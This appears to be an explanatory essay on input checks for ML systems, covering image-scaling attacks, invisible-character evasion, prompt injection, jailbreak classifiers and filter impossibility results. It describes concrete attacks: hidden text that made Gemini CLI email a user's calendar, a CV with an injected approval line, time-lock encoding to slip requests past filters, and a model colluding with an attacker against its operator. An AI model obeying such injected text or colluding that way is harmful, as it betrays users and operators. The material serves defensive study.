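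An attack designed for images ignores such rules. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) presents a program that learned rules from data on network intrusions and phishing pages. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from a standard gradient attack broke these rules, so a rule check would have rejected them before they reached the model. When the program instead changed the adversarial examples to fit the rules, it restored 34% of the model's accuracy in one domain.

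But an attacker can add the rules to his search, just as he can add a learned detector. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) translates each rule into a penalty that is zero only if the record obeys it. The rule about credit accounts becomes

$$g=\max(\text{open accounts}-\text{total accounts},\ 0)$$

A record that lists 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2. The program searches for a record that fools the model and has a penalty of zero for every rule, and it tries to repair records that still break a rule.

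*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) combines a fast gradient attack with a slower search and tests the combination on four datasets and five types of neural network. Its gradient attack was better than earlier ones at producing records that fool the model and obey the rules. An 82% violation rate therefore depends more on the attack used than on how well the rules protect the model. The rules still block some manipulations, and *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* concludes that attackers probably have less room to manipulate inputs than experiments without rules suggested.

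How much an attacker can falsify without failing the checks depends on which fields he can change. A loan applicant who enters both his number of open accounts and his total number of accounts can easily make them agree. If the lender gets the total from a credit bureau, the applicant can't claim more open accounts than that total, but he can still claim fewer than he has. If the bureau supplies both numbers, he can't change either. Many real attackers may never search for false records that pass the checks, since there is little evidence that they use gradients.

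### Messages between vehicles

Cars can also broadcast their position and speed to each other by radio, so that a driver or an automated car can react to vehicles hidden behind a bend. A digital signature can show which car sent a message, but not whether the position in it is true.

Researchers often compare checks on such messages with VeReMi, a set of simulated traffic messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five of its manipulations:

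- the same position in every message
- a new random position in every message
- the true position plus a fixed offset
- random speeds
- true messages that the sender has delayed.

Some of these false reports contradict themselves. A car can't jump to a random place between two messages, or stay in one place while it reports driving at 50 km/h. A fixed offset is harder to detect because the false position moves exactly as the real car does. The receiver needs evidence from outside the message to catch it.

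*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) gets this evidence from the radio signal. The receiver drops a message if the claimed position lies beyond radio range, or if the claimed distance is too far from the distance it estimates from the signal:

$$\lvert d_{\text{claimed}}-d_{\text{signal}}\rvert>\tau\, d_{\text{signal}}$$

With a tolerance of 20% and an estimated distance of 100 metres, the receiver drops a message from a car that claims to be 150 metres away but accepts a claim of 115 metres. It also accepts a false position 100 metres away in the opposite direction, because the test measures only distance. The test can't check a message that another car has forwarded, because the signal then comes from the forwarding car. The designers chose not to lower a sender's reputation after a failed test, because when they tried it, noise in the estimates caused honest cars to lose reputation.

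*CATS* (2025) reports how another system filtered messages in simulated city traffic, where 2.5% of cars had a faulty sensor and another 2.5% were attackers. It compares CATS with two settings of an older reputation system. CATS let through 257 times fewer bad messages than the setting meant to catch as many as possible, but it dropped three times as many good messages as the setting meant to avoid false alarms. These ratios don't show what share of bad messages CATS catches or how many honest drivers lose a warning. On average, CATS excluded a misbehaving car in less than 58 seconds, but at 100 km/h a car travels about 1.6 kilometres in that time.

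Even exact detection rates would not measure how much harm the missed messages do. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) points out that cars in message datasets do not react to the false messages. Detection rates therefore count a missed message that would make ten cars brake the same as one that every driver would ignore.

Reports from several cars may also look more independent than they are. In a Sybil attack, one sender pretends to be many vehicles. If one transmitter invents five cars that all report an accident, the receiver has only one source, as Google did with the 99 phones in the handcart.

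### When cross-checks held

The checks in these studies worked when the attacker could not remove the evidence against him. Sun and colleagues' attacker could add laser points but could not stop the genuine pulses from passing through his fake car. PercepGuard did best when the attacker could change the picture but not the car's own speed. In both cases, the remaining evidence also had to conflict with the false result the attacker wanted. The label "person", for example, conflicts with a speed of 50 km/h but not with one of 3 km/h.

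The system also has to keep using the genuine evidence when it conflicts with the rest. In Shen and colleagues' attack, the laser positions were usually good enough to expose the false signals, but failed to do so when the filter stopped accepting them. Engineers therefore need to test how the rule that combines the sources performs under attack, including when a genuine source is temporarily imprecise.

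The check also has to cover the mistake the attacker wants to cause. A test for fake cars can't find a cone that the detection model has missed. Before relying on a cross-check, a defender can list every action an attacker might take, such as shaping an object, transmitting a signal or filling in a form, and note which sources each one affects. If one action can mislead all the sources, they count as a single source for that attack.

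## Whether the check and the model read the same data

Suppose the power company tests the number in its weather feed before other software converts the temperature to Celsius. On a July afternoon an attacker leaves the number at 24 but changes the unit label from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The number passes the range test, and the forecasting model receives −4 °C.

Many steps can change an input between the check and the model. Software resizes and crops pictures, decodes files, and splits text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model processes. If $T$ stands for all these steps, a check that runs before them examines the input $x$, but the model receives $T(x)$. An attacker can therefore look for a harmless $x$ for which $T(x)$ is harmful. Researchers have studied this attack most thoroughly for pictures.

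### How a picture changes when it shrinks

Suppose a photograph has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the model accepts only 100 by 100. The simplest way to shrink the photograph, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each 10 by 10 block and discards the rest. An attacker can therefore control the whole picture that the model receives by changing only the 10,000 pixels that are kept, which are 1% of the photograph.

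Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used this to make a picture of a sheep that shrinks to a picture of a wolf. Let $S$ be the sheep, $W$ the wolf and Δ the change to the large picture. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert T(S+\Delta)-W\rVert_\infty\le\eta$$

where η is the largest error he accepts in any pixel of the small picture. The protected model does not appear in this formula. The attack works just as well on a model that resists adversarial examples, because that model receives a wolf and correctly labels it "wolf". The attacker could have sent an ordinary photograph of a wolf instead. He gains something from the disguise only if a person or a check judges the large picture.

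Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out which scaling methods allow this. For a square picture, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

$$r\le\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

Here β is the factor by which each side shrinks, and σ is the width, in pixels, of the area that the method combines into one new pixel. In our example β is 10, so nearest-neighbour scaling, with a σ of 1, uses 1% of the pixels. Bilinear and bicubic scaling are smoother. In the widely used libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow, they have a σ of 2 and 4, so they use 4% and 16%. The attacker can lower these shares by sending a larger picture. At 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, nearest-neighbour scaling uses 0.25% of the pixels.

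Quiring and colleagues showed manipulated pictures to 36 people. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow methods, most participants did not notice the hidden picture once the sides shrank by a factor of more than five.

### Attacks on deployed services

Xiao and colleagues found that the default scaling methods of three common machine-learning frameworks were vulnerable. They then altered 935 photographs, none of which showed sheep, so that each would become a picture of a sheep when scaled down. The image recognition services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled all of them as a sheep or a goat. Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

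None of these companies had published the size or the scaling method it used, but this secrecy gave little protection because there were only 600 likely combinations. Xiao and colleagues could test four with each query, so finding the right one took 150 queries and a few minutes.

The problem returned with language models that accept pictures. Some no longer need a fixed picture size, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads to save computation. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a form of prompt injection in which written instructions appear in a picture only after it is shrunk. The security company made the attack work on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's assistant.

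In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini's command-line tool, which didn't show the user the smaller version that the model received. Text hidden in the picture made the model send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. Nobody had to approve this, because the connected service's default settings accepted every action automatically. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the large picture instead of the smaller version.

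Trail of Bits gives no success rates. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% across different scaling factors for an attack that adjusts the picture in response to the model's answers, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adjust it.

### Making every pixel count

Quiring and colleagues tested two remedies. One is area scaling, which replaces each block with the average of all its pixels. Suppose every pixel in a 10 by 10 block has a brightness of 50 and the attacker wants the new pixel to have 200. He has to change only one pixel under nearest-neighbour scaling, but at least 74 of the 100 under area scaling, even if he sets each to the maximum of 255.

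Quiring and colleagues designed new attacks against area scaling, and these always produced the small picture they wanted. But the attacks overwrote so much of the large picture that the small one was visible in it every time. The attack designed to alter as few pixels as possible usually altered about half of them, and 28% at best. So area scaling doesn't stop an attacker from controlling the small picture, but it forces the large picture to show the same content, which a person or an automated check can then notice.

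The other remedy works with any scaling method. The defender knows which pixels the method will use, so before shrinking the image she replaces each of them with the median of the surrounding pixels that the method won't use. To control a median, an attacker has to change about half of those surrounding pixels.

With this filter in place, none of the existing attacks made the model predict the class the attacker wanted. The filter restored the model's original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attacked pictures and left about 99% of predictions on unaltered pictures unchanged. Attackers who knew about the filter succeeded only when they could change more than about 40% of the pixels around each point, and even changing 20% left obvious marks. Both remedies take more time than nearest-neighbour scaling but far less than running the image classifier.

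*Decamouflage* (2020) objects that such remedies may not work with existing scaling software and can reduce picture quality, and proposes a detector instead. The median filter seems to reduce quality only slightly, given how few predictions it changed. Area scaling has a more noticeable drawback, since it leaves faint traces of the attack in the small picture and the model doesn't always recover the correct label.

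### Why detectors are weaker here

A scaling attack works because a few pixels determine the result of scaling, but altering those pixels leaves traces. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) studied these traces in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. The altered pixels are evenly spaced, so they produce peaks at predictable places in the picture's frequency spectrum, which breaks the picture down into coarse and fine patterns. A detector that looked for these peaks found every attack that replaced the whole picture, with no false alarms.

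When the attack inserted only a small patch, the best detector classified 90% of the pictures correctly. Half of the test pictures were clean and about 1% of those raised false alarms, so the detector caught roughly 81% of the attacks. An attacker who knew about the frequency detectors could evade them. Detectors that compare pixels directly, for example with those of a repaired copy, were harder for such an attacker to evade but caught fewer of the small patches.

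The attacker could hide the peaks because the scaling method still ignored most of the picture, which left him free to choose how to alter it. Area scaling and the median filter take that freedom away, so he can no longer control the small picture while keeping the large one unchanged. Detectors are still useful because they alert an operator to an attack, which a silent repair does not, and can protect a system whose scaling software nobody can change.

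However, the remedies remove only this cause. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, had an image generator build instructions into textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. Models usually missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but could read it at 64 by 64. Averaging preserves the letters because they consist of broad light and dark areas. In a test with 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with either area scaling or a simple median filter.

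This kind of attack needs the picture to be shrunk drastically. On four commercial models, it worked on average 59% of the time at 64 by 64 pixels, 18% at 128 by 128 and 6% at 336 by 336. Zhao and colleagues also tested a check that reads each picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if text keeps appearing only in the smaller ones. The check reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 24% in one test, and from 43% to 15% in another, after the attackers had adapted once. It rejected none of the 110 clean pictures in the two tests, but it has to process every picture ten times.

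These results support Trail of Bits' view that choosing the safest scaling method is not enough. Area scaling is still worth using, because it stops the attacks that rely on ignored pixels.

### Inaudible commands

With sound, the microphone can change the data. Xiao and colleagues compare their work with DolphinAttack, which shifts a spoken command to ultrasonic frequencies that people can't hear. A microphone's electronics slightly distort strong ultrasound, and the distortion contains the command at its normal pitch. In 2017, Guoming Zhang and colleagues used the attack to give commands to seven speech recognition systems, including Apple's Siri and Google Now.

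A person in the room would normally notice a stranger talking to her phone, but she can't hear a command sent by ultrasound. Examining the recording may not help either, because the electronics have turned the ultrasound, the most suspicious feature, into an ordinary command, perhaps with slight distortions. The surest remedy is therefore to block ultrasound before the electronics can distort it. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat talk announcement, also names later audio processing as a possible way to smuggle in instructions.

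### Invisible characters

The text that software extracts from a file can also differ from the text people see on the page. Xiao and colleagues mention an attack that causes this in PDF files by tampering with the fonts.

An attacker can also use invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some with no width, which have legitimate uses such as marking where a long word may break across lines. Suppose a filter rejects messages that contain the word "password". If an attacker inserts an invisible character after the fourth letter, the word looks the same to a person, but a simple filter no longer finds it. If other software then removes the invisible character, the model receives the forbidden word intact. Otherwise, the word may reach the model as unusual tokens, and the model may misread a sentence that looks normal on the screen.

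Nicholas Boucher and colleagues measured the second effect in *Bad Characters*, published in 2021. They made hidden changes to text using invisible characters, look-alike letters, and control codes that reorder or delete text. A single change could seriously worsen the results of vulnerable language models, and three could make most of them useless.

Ordinary text preparation can open similar gaps. Quiring (2023), in the slides for *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, counts tokenisation and conversion to lower case among the steps attackers might exploit. For example, a filter that blocks only the lower-case "password" will accept "PASSWORD", which a later step may convert to the blocked word.

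### Where to put the check

A content check should examine the exact data that the model will receive, after the last transformation. The system should then pass that same copy to the model. If the check downloads a web page and the model downloads it again a second later, an attacker's server can send each a different page.

This rule works well when the final form contains something forbidden. A filter that runs after invisible characters are removed finds "password", and a check that reads the shrunken picture can find the hidden instructions. Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of what the model will receive, or limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. The company considers it even more important that text in a picture cannot start a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

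But the final form can also look normal. The wolf is a natural photograph, and nothing in the small picture shows that it came from a picture of a sheep. Only comparing the two versions reveals the manipulation. The small picture also lacks 99% of the original pixels, along with any traces of editing they contained.

Some rules work only on the raw data. A digital signature covers the exact file the camera produced, so it no longer matches after the image is resized. Decoding often discards the time, place and camera model, which an insurer might want to compare with a claim. An operator who needs these rules has to check the signature and metadata before any transformation and the content after the last one. She also has to update the content check whenever the model's input size or text preparation changes.

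The power company also needs to check both the raw feed and the converted data. A range test after the conversion would reject −4 °C in July, but in January that temperature is believable, and the best clue may be the sudden change of the unit label in the raw feed from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

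## Whether free text can be checked before a language model reads it

A range test can reject a reading of −4 °C in July because engineers know what temperatures to expect then. Free text has no such range, because almost any fluent sentence is plausible in some context and a language model has to accept sentences that nobody has written before.

Whether a sentence is an attack can also depend on who wrote it. "Send me the March invoices" is a normal request when the owner of a mailbox types it to her AI assistant. If the same words arrive in a stranger's email and the assistant acts on them, the stranger gets the invoices. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in material that a language model reads to make the model follow his instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who phrases a request so that the model gives an answer it was trained to refuse.

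### Why the remedy for databases doesn't work here

Web developers had a similar problem with databases. A shop's website might build a database command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types. A visitor can then type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by a command of his own, which the database runs. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands.

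The remedy is a parameterised query. The website first sends the command with a gap where the name belongs, so the database can interpret the command before it receives the name. The website then sends the name, which the database only compares with the stored names. The database never executes what the visitor types, so the visitor can type anything and nobody has to recognise an attack.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warns that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands in SQL. A model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. For example, a recruiter's software might ask a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling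 the model to approve the candidate. Developers can make this attack less likely to work by putting tags around the CV or training the model to give their own instructions priority, but neither method enforces a boundary as a parameterised query does. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved in the way SQL injection was.

Without such a boundary, a check in front of the model has to judge the text itself.

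### Perplexity filters

Some automated attacks on language models add a string of characters that looks random, because a search program chose it only for its effect on the model. A perplexity filter looks for such strings. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to token $w_i$ given the tokens before it. If a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the typical probability (the fourth root) is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A random-looking string whose tokens each have a probability of 1/10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000.

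A small, separate language model can calculate a message's perplexity, so the filter can run before the protected model. The filter should examine short stretches of text, because averaging over a long message hides a short string of strange tokens. If 96 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and four strange ones have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of about 26. A ten-token stretch containing those four and six ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 240.

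Serial numbers, computer code and rare languages can also have high perplexity, so a strict threshold causes false alarms. The main weakness is that a person or another language model can write an attack in ordinary sentences. The stranger's request for the March invoices is as predictable as the owner's. Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, not what the text asks for or whether the writer may ask for it. An attacker who uses a search program can also add low perplexity to its objective, just as attackers of image classifiers add a detector's score to theirs.

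### Classifiers trained on known attacks

A trained text detector can catch fluent attacks if they resemble past attacks it was trained on, as with the detectors trained on altered images.

The simplest check is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises developers to be wary of such lists because an attacker can reword an instruction in unlimited ways. A trained classifier catches some rewordings, but the attacker can keep rewording until one passes. The classifier can also raise false alarms, for instance when an IT department's email warns staff about prompt injection and quotes sentences the classifier has learned to reject.

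*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to make its classifiers less dependent on past attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might, for example, permit explaining school chemistry but forbid helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes many questions and answers for each kind, and software translates and rephrases them and adds known jailbreak techniques. The researchers then train two classifiers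 on the results. One checks the user's input before the model answers, while the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. If a new danger appears, engineers can change the rules and generate new examples.

The company invited 405 people to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but this figure is rough and could be as low as 3,200. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

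However, that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product useless. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it with automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attempts from 86% to below 5%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation. These figures are much better for a product, but the thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this version.

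Sharma and colleagues also measured how much the input classifier contributes. They took a random tenth of the participants' queries and ran them with different parts of the defence switched on. About 14% succeeded against the model without classifiers, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both. The first figure is low probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. But the participants had prepared for both classifiers. They would have written different queries against an input classifier alone, and more than 2% might have succeeded.

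### Judging the question and the answer together

Some harmful exchanges look harmless to a classifier that reads only the question or only the answer. The user's intent may not be clear until the model starts to answer, and the answer may be in a code that is explained only in the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together.

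They again paid people to attack each system, this time with eight target questions. The table counts an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost compared with the first row | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
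| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| The same in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Participants found vulnerabilities about half as often when one classifier judged the question and answer together, but this rests on two cases. At the rate in the first row, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. Luck is a less likely explanation because the two-stage system had an equally low rate over many more attempts, although it also used newer classifiers. None of these trials tested an input classifier alone, so the best evidence that checking the input alone is not enough is still the drop from 2% to 0.5% in 2025.

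The final system saves computation by using a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the protected model's internal values while it writes. The model has to calculate these values anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a small language model that reads the exchange, and the system combined both scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system would have refused one query in 2,000 (0.05%). Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% the year before, but most of that improvement doesn't come from the new design, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

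People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak (a method that works on all the target questions). This is a strong result for a deployed filter, though it doesn't prove that no such jailbreak exists. Nobody in the paid programme had found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

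The final system also no longer checks the input before the model reads it. The probe needs the model's internal values, and both stages evaluate the answer as well as the question, so the model may have written part of the answer before either stage flags a problem.

### Prompt injection in current agents

Written rules suit jailbreaks because some content is dangerous whoever asks for it. They help less with prompt injection, where the injected request may be one that the user could properly make. A classifier that reads only a request for the March invoices can't determine whether it is an attack. It also needs the source of the text and the user's instructions to the agent, a language model that can act for the user, for example by clicking buttons in a web browser or sending emails.

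Anthropic publishes figures for attacks on its agents with and without "safeguards". The safeguards may include more than input filters, so the difference between the columns is at best an upper limit on what a filter contributes. The first row of the table comes directly from Anthropic. The other two come from VentureBeat's articles on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which report figures from the system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) of February and May 2026.

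| Model and agent | What the figure counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, web browser | Attacks that succeeded | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, operates a computer screen | Cases with a success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | Attempts that succeeded | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The tests differ, so the rows don't show whether one model is safer than another. Within each row, safeguards made a large difference in the browser and a modest one for the agent that operates a screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt against that agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, which means much of the danger came from repeated attempts. The quality of the safeguards also matters, since an older set reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

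The models have also become harder to hijack. In the browser test of May 2026, the attack success rate without safeguards was 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

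Even an average success rate of 0.2% can matter, because someone who puts an instruction on a popular web page gets a new attempt with every agent that visits. At that rate, if 10,000 agents read the page, about 20 would follow the instruction. The actual number could be zero or far higher, because agents that run the same model tend to react similarly to the same text.

Companies also measure different things. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services (VentureBeat). A good score is therefore little evidence of how the model would handle new attacks.

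### Filters weaker than the model they guard

An input filter has to use much less computation than the model behind it, or checking a message will take about as much computation as answering it. This creates a gap that attackers can use. For instance, a large model may read a rare language that a small filter can't. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can close this gap, provided that time-lock puzzles exist.

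A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The best-known one asks for

$$s=r^{(2^t)}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are secret prime numbers and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Take $n=77$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. Someone who doesn't know the primes starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The result is 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11. He can replace the exponent, 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 at once.

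For numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a shortcut that works without knowing the primes. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The attacker can set the number of squarings, $t$, so that the large model has time to finish but the filter doesn't.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in an innocent-looking message:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts his request with a key derived from the solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
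2. He uses these digits to choose between equally natural wordings, such as "Hi" or "Hello", throughout an ordinary message.
3. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A language model normally uses random numbers to pick its words, so an attack worded using random-looking digits instead resembles an innocent message written by a model. A filter much faster than the model can't tell the two apart, so if it accepts nearly all the innocent messages, it also accepts nearly all the attacks.

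Tramèr's theorem on detectors covers small changes to an input, whereas this result sets no limit on how the attacker may write. But the result shows only that such a model can exist. The model in the proof is built to look for hidden digits and solve puzzles, which ordinary language models are not. Ball and colleagues accept that it is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone used them, citing a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that cost more than $60 million in 2016.

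The main theorem also does not rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in one, since an operator who had such a filter and trusted it could use it in place of the model. They also show that even much slower filters fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker. This result applies only to a model that works against its operator.

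They conclude that no filter outside the model can make it safe, and that a defence needs access to the model's internals. This follows from the proof as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, but the proof doesn't show how many real attacks a filter would miss on an ordinary model. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system reads the internals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the theorem doesn't show that such probes work either.

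### Correcting the answer without detecting the attack

A defence doesn't have to recognise an attack if it can still give a good answer. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compare detection, which flags manipulated inputs, with mitigation, which answers them correctly. They proved that for classification, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. For tasks where a model generates an answer and many answers can be right, they constructed a case where mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that several advanced forms of encryption and digital proof are secure.

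Disagreement between models is a useful warning sign when a task has only one right answer. If two classifiers label the same picture differently, at least one is wrong, so the defender can raise an alarm, as in feature squeezing. But when two language models summarize a report differently, both summaries may be good, so the defender can't treat the disagreement as a sign of manipulation.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of the paper, shows how computing after the input arrives can help. In its artificial task, every question belongs to a level in a long calculation, and a correct answer must carry the calculation further, for example from level 10,000 to at least level 10,100. A model that is fixed after training can't go far beyond the work its developers put into it. An attacker can feed the model's answers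 back as new questions until it fails, then send the question it failed on in encrypted form, so that the defender can't tell its level. A defender who computes after receiving the question can continue the calculation by the required number of steps even while the question is encrypted, so she doesn't need to find out whether someone chose it to make her fail.

Nobody has shown that everyday language tasks have this structure. But the result does show that a system can withstand attacks it fails to detect, and Gluch and colleagues think it supports experiments in which models were often harder to attack when they spent longer on an answer. Ball and colleagues proved that filters that rewrite every prompt before the model reads it can also fail if hidden patterns in the text survive the rewriting, so such filters are not a general solution.

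### What a filter costs the attacker

Defenders of filters can accept all these results and still want one, because it makes attacks slower and less useful. Four universal jailbreaks for the older Anthropic system took people an average of 27 hours to find. Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises, of the kind that had fooled the older classifiers, to a set of hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They worry about that wide range, since an attacker might find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

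Extra effort matters most when the attacker needs many good answers. If a dangerous process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that their classifiers greatly reduce the danger, but they call it only an illustration. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next.

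Defenders have less of this advantage against prompt injection, because a single successful attack may be enough to steal a password. David C still expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and advises operators to log what the model reads and does and to investigate failed actions.

### Limiting what the agent may do

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Since a model will sometimes be tricked, he recommends ordinary software that restricts its actions, whatever the model has read. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email may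 not open its owner's calendar, because the stranger may not open it.

Developers can apply this rule by splitting the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and decides which actions to take. The other reads the emails but can't take actions, and ordinary software treats its output as data. If the user asks for a summary of today's mail, the first model's plan contains no step that sends invoices, and no email can add one. This restores some of the separation between instructions and data that parameterised queries give a database.

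Another method, information flow control, labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label when the data is copied or combined. A rule might then forbid sending any file to an address that came from an outside email. Microsoft uses this approach in its FIDES system, alongside filters that try to detect attacks (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*). The rule works equally well on attacks that no filter has recognised, provided the labels are right and every action goes through the software that enforces the rule.

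Such limits make an agent less useful. An assistant that isn't allowed to act on outside emails can't accept a meeting invitation on its own. If it asks for approval each time, the user may start clicking "yes" without reading. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Permission limits also don't help when the harm comes from the model's answer itself. A jailbreak needs no special permissions, because the attacker only wants to read the answer. A model that is only allowed to score CVs can still give a poor candidate a high score because of a sentence hidden in the CV, and the recruiter then relies on that score.

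## Whether unusual inputs can be told from manipulated ones

A recruiter's filter flags a CV because of its odd wording. The applicant may have hidden an instruction in it, or she may have translated it from another language. The filter can only measure how unusual the text is, and honest people often send unusual data. A weather feed that reports the hottest day on record may be correct. Manipulated data can also look ordinary. If the feed reports 24 °C on a 21 °C afternoon, the reading is false but not unusual.

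When the check flags an input, the defender therefore still has to estimate how likely it is that someone manipulated it.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are manipulated. A check with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general,

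$$P(\text{manipulated}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

where $b$ is the base rate (here 0.01%), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% hardly helps, because it adds only five real alarms to the 9,999 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the check may flag no more than 95 legitimate inputs, so its false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.01%.

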